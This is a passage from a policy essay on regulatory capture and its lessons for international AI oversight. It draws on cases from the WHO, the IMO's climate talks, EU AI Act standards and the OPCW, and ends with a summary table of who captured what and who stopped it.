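Joint approval also affects honest mistakes. Suppose each of two regulators wrongly approves 10% of dangerous AI models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a model, 1% of dangerous models and 81% of safe ones get through. If either can approve it, the figures are 19% and 99%. Laffont gives a condition for choosing between these procedures. When the two error rates are equal, joint approval is better if

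(1 − v) × V > v × W

where v is the share of models that are safe, V is the harm a dangerous model does and W is the benefit of a safe one. If one model in 100 is dangerous, joint approval is worth having only when a dangerous model does more than 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That might be true of models that could help people make biological weapons. It is unlikely to be true of a program that sorts holiday photographs.

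### The World Health Organization and the 2009 pandemic

Cihon and colleagues cited the 2009 influenza pandemic as a case of undue corporate influence on a central body, but the inquiries that followed the pandemic support a more limited conclusion.

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009. Several governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so the companies had a great deal to gain. An emergency committee advised the WHO's head, and the organisation kept the members' names secret, saying this would protect them from outside pressure. The illness turned out much milder than many people had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

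In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had also done paid work for companies that made them. The WHO had not published those interests with the guidance. That month the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised the WHO's secrecy and accused health authorities of wasting public money. The WHO named the members of its emergency committee on swine flu that August, after the pandemic had ended.

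In 2011, a committee of outside experts convened by the WHO found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the organisation's decisions, but it criticised the WHO's secrecy and poor handling of conflicts of interest. A committee may be too lenient when it reviews the organisation that convened it, though critics had not produced direct evidence that companies had bought a decision either. The case shows how companies could have captured the WHO without showing that they did.

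Other institutions exposed the undisclosed payments, as supporters of overlapping bodies would expect. National governments also kept control of their own spending, and Poland refused to buy the vaccines, objecting to the manufacturers' terms on liability. But most governments with contracts had signed them before the pandemic and agreed that a WHO declaration would trigger them, so their separate health ministries all depended on one organisation's decision.

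The WHO later adopted stricter rules for dealing with companies, which few international organisations have done. *Industry Lobbying and Interest Blind Access Norms at International Organizations* describes the usual approach, which gives trade associations and public-interest charities access on the same terms. The article warns against separating the two rigidly, because companies also bring useful knowledge, and recommends better registration and disclosure. Durkee's *International Lobbying Law* shows why disclosure matters. International bodies created a special "consultant" status for outside groups, once held largely by groups such as Amnesty International, but many holders are now industry groups such as the World Coal Association. No single law on lobbying covers all these organisations, according to *How International Organizations Regulate Lobbyist Access*, so a new AI agency would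 have to write its own rules.

### Company delegates at the shipping agency

Companies have had seats in governments' own delegations at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. *Corporate Capture of the IMO*, a 2017 report by InfluenceMap, a group that studies corporate lobbying, found that direct business interests had represented 31% of countries, at least in part, at the environment committee's latest meeting. Trade associations attend meetings at other UN agencies too, but InfluenceMap found no other agency where companies attended as formal representatives of states, gCaptain reported. The IMO does not regulate how governments choose their delegates, according to a Transparency International study covered by Bunker Index (2018).

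This arrangement suits an industry whose ships can easily change flags. Shipowners can register vessels in countries where they have never lived, and the countries with the largest registries earn fees from these registrations. Transparency International warned that five of these countries might have undue influence at the IMO. InfluenceMap reported that the main shipping associations had lobbied to put off any climate regulation until 2023. Delegate lists alone can't show how much of the delay the companies caused, but the agency's slow progress matched the companies' position.

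The IMO is worth capturing because its rules apply unusually widely. As Prehn (2025) explains, a majority of states can adopt binding rules that governments then enforce against ships from countries that voted against them, and even from countries outside the agreement. A shipowner therefore can't escape a rule just by registering a ship in another country.

In April 2025 the IMO's members voted to approve a draft climate rule, the Net-Zero Framework. It would have limited emissions from ships' fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits. The money would have gone to a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. The International Chamber of Shipping, one of the associations that InfluenceMap had accused of delay, now supported the plan because its members wanted one global rule instead of many regional ones.

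The opposition came from governments. Before the October 2025 meeting that was supposed to adopt the framework, the American government threatened the framework's supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions. Saudi Arabia then proposed postponing the decision for a year, and members agreed by 57 votes to 49. Postponement needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption would have required two-thirds.

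*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework was still largely intact in September 2026, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. In late November, most of the states that spoke at a working group still backed its design, according to a University College London summary cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But the group did not agree on a text, and some delegations had begun to argue that the treaty did not allow mandatory payments. The IMO then gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to its regular committee, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

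On 4 December IMO members put off the decision for the second time. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay, since most had backed the core of the framework. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended not holding a vote. He said that forcing one at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the detailed guidelines and arrange the checks that the rule would need (quoted in Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

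Members instead approved an outline for a weaker rule. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes a new option that would let a shipping company invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The option is based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because the company could earn a return on the investment, it might profit from missing its target. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027.

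The United States came close to capturing the IMO when it used threats unrelated to shipping policy to change how other members voted on a costly rule. The IMO's members had agreed in 2023 to aim for net-zero emissions by about 2050. Opposing the rule would not necessarily have been capture, since a government may sincerely think a rule is bad. The IMO uses majority voting and has no national vetoes, but voting rules do not protect a delegate whose country fears punishment in other areas.

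Overlapping institutions have given supporters of the framework other ways to pursue their goals. The EU has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024, though it can't easily charge a ship sailing from Brazil to China. Tuvalu's foreign minister said island states were willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice. A court opinion could strengthen their argument, but it would not make ships pay for their emissions.

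### How companies shaped the EU's rules on AI

Companies lobbied on the EU's AI Act both directly and through governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were among the firms building these models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, so the companies and their governments lost on the main issue, but it left many practical details to a code of practice.

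Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The European Commission arranged separate workshops between those experts and the companies that make the models. Campaign groups complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The March 2025 draft made assessment optional for some risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, that an earlier draft had made it mandatory to assess.

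The final code, published in July 2025, still required developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, which limits what they can gain by staying out. On this evidence, companies weakened parts of the code but did not control it.

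Companies have a stronger position in the committees that write technical standards. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, and European standards bodies turn these into detailed instructions. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the 143 members of the main AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. Committee work is slow, technical and usually unpaid, so people whose employers benefit from it are more likely to do it.

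The standards were also late. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have standards to follow. The rules would start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, or as late as August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

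This was much of what the companies had asked for. That doesn't show that they slowed the standards on purpose, since the work was difficult and the timetable was short. But the case reveals a weakness in any law that depends on the industry it regulates to finish the standards. If the law can't take effect without the industry's help, the industry can delay it without having to win the argument about what it should require.

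Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for an early study of capture in US AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academic research and 9 mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews provide informed opinions about how influence works in one country, but they don't measure how often it succeeds. Most of the methods the experts described would work on both a single agency and overlapping bodies, because a company that shapes what researchers study and what officials consider urgent does not need to lobby each institution separately.

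*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes how a regulator can be captured without taking a bribe. Accurate information about a company takes effort to find, so the regulator may pass on the less accurate version that the company provides for free. An overworked official at an AI agency might rely on a developer's own safety tests in this way, and several separate bodies might all rely on the same tests. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and finding independent funding for it. A single agency could probably afford a better laboratory, but separate laboratories would be more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

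### Hosts and funders

Estache and Wren-Lewis warn that a supranational regulator may favour a country that pays most of the regulator's costs, or one much larger than the other members. International donors can cause a similar bias if they favour companies that operate across the region. Estache and Wren-Lewis recommend spreading the funding among many contributors, which is easier for a universal agency than for a small body with one generous host, such as WAICO in Shanghai.

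But a funder doesn't need to pay most of an agency's budget to influence it. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, demanded the removal of its director-general, José Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation, which could have sent inspectors there before the American invasion. With the budget under threat, members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, and 43 abstained.

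Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In 2003 the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but by then his successor was in office and the war in Iraq had begun. For an AI agency, this is a reason to guarantee the director's term and several years of funding in advance. Those protections would also make it harder to remove a director whom a company had captured.

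### Who captured what, and who stopped it

The table covers the clearest cases of capture or suspected capture. "Another body" includes journalists and researchers as well as institutions.

| Case | Who gained | Route | Did another body expose or undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide exemptions under the ozone treaty | American growers | Their government requested exemptions | The treaty's own experts and repeated renewals reduced them |
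| HFC-23 credits | Factory owners, investors and the Chinese government | Companies supplied the first version of the rule; officials defended it | Researchers and campaigners exposed it; the EU stopped buying |
| Medicine patents at the WTO | Drug companies | They moved the issue to a stronger forum and supplied much of the text | Health bodies and campaigners helped win a limited waiver |
| Closure of the WTO's appeal court | The United States | Veto over appointments | A substitute court undid it among its participants |
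| Nuclear trade with India | India and its suppliers | American pressure on a group that decides by consensus | No |
| WHO during the 2009 pandemic | Possibly drug and vaccine makers | Paid work for expert advisers | Journalists exposed the payments; a review found no effect on decisions |
| Early climate talks at the IMO | Shipping companies | Seats in national delegations | Campaigners exposed it; the EU later charged ships itself |
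| IMO climate rule since 2025 | The United States and oil producers | Threats, then a vote to postpone | Everyone could see it; nobody had undone it by December 2026 |
| Removal of the chemical weapons director | The United States | Threat to the budget | A tribunal ruled it unlawful, too late to change the outcome |
| EU code and standards for AI | AI companies | Drafting workshops and standards committees | Campaigners criticised it; the standards work continued |

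Companies usually worked through governments or through technical drafting. Outsiders found out about most of these efforts, sometimes years later, and in several cases reduced what the companies gained. Outsiders had the most effect when they controlled something the company needed, as the EU did when it refused to accept the carbon credits, and less when they relied on publicity alone.

Powerful states were harder to stop. The United States acted openly in all four of its cases, so exposing its actions added little. Three involved central organisations, and in the fourth it pressured a small specialised group over nuclear trade with India. These cases can be read as supporting both theories, because a central body gave one government something valuable to block and a looser arrangement let it get an exception through a smaller group. The only effective response from other states was the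 substitute trade court, which could not bind the United States.

The list favours cases that somebody discovered and recorded, so it probably overstates how vigilant outsiders are. It also contains few weak institutions, perhaps because nobody bothers to capture a body whose decisions don't matter. An AI forum that only publishes recommendations would appear free of capture by this measure, but it would become a more attractive target once its members let it forbid a model.
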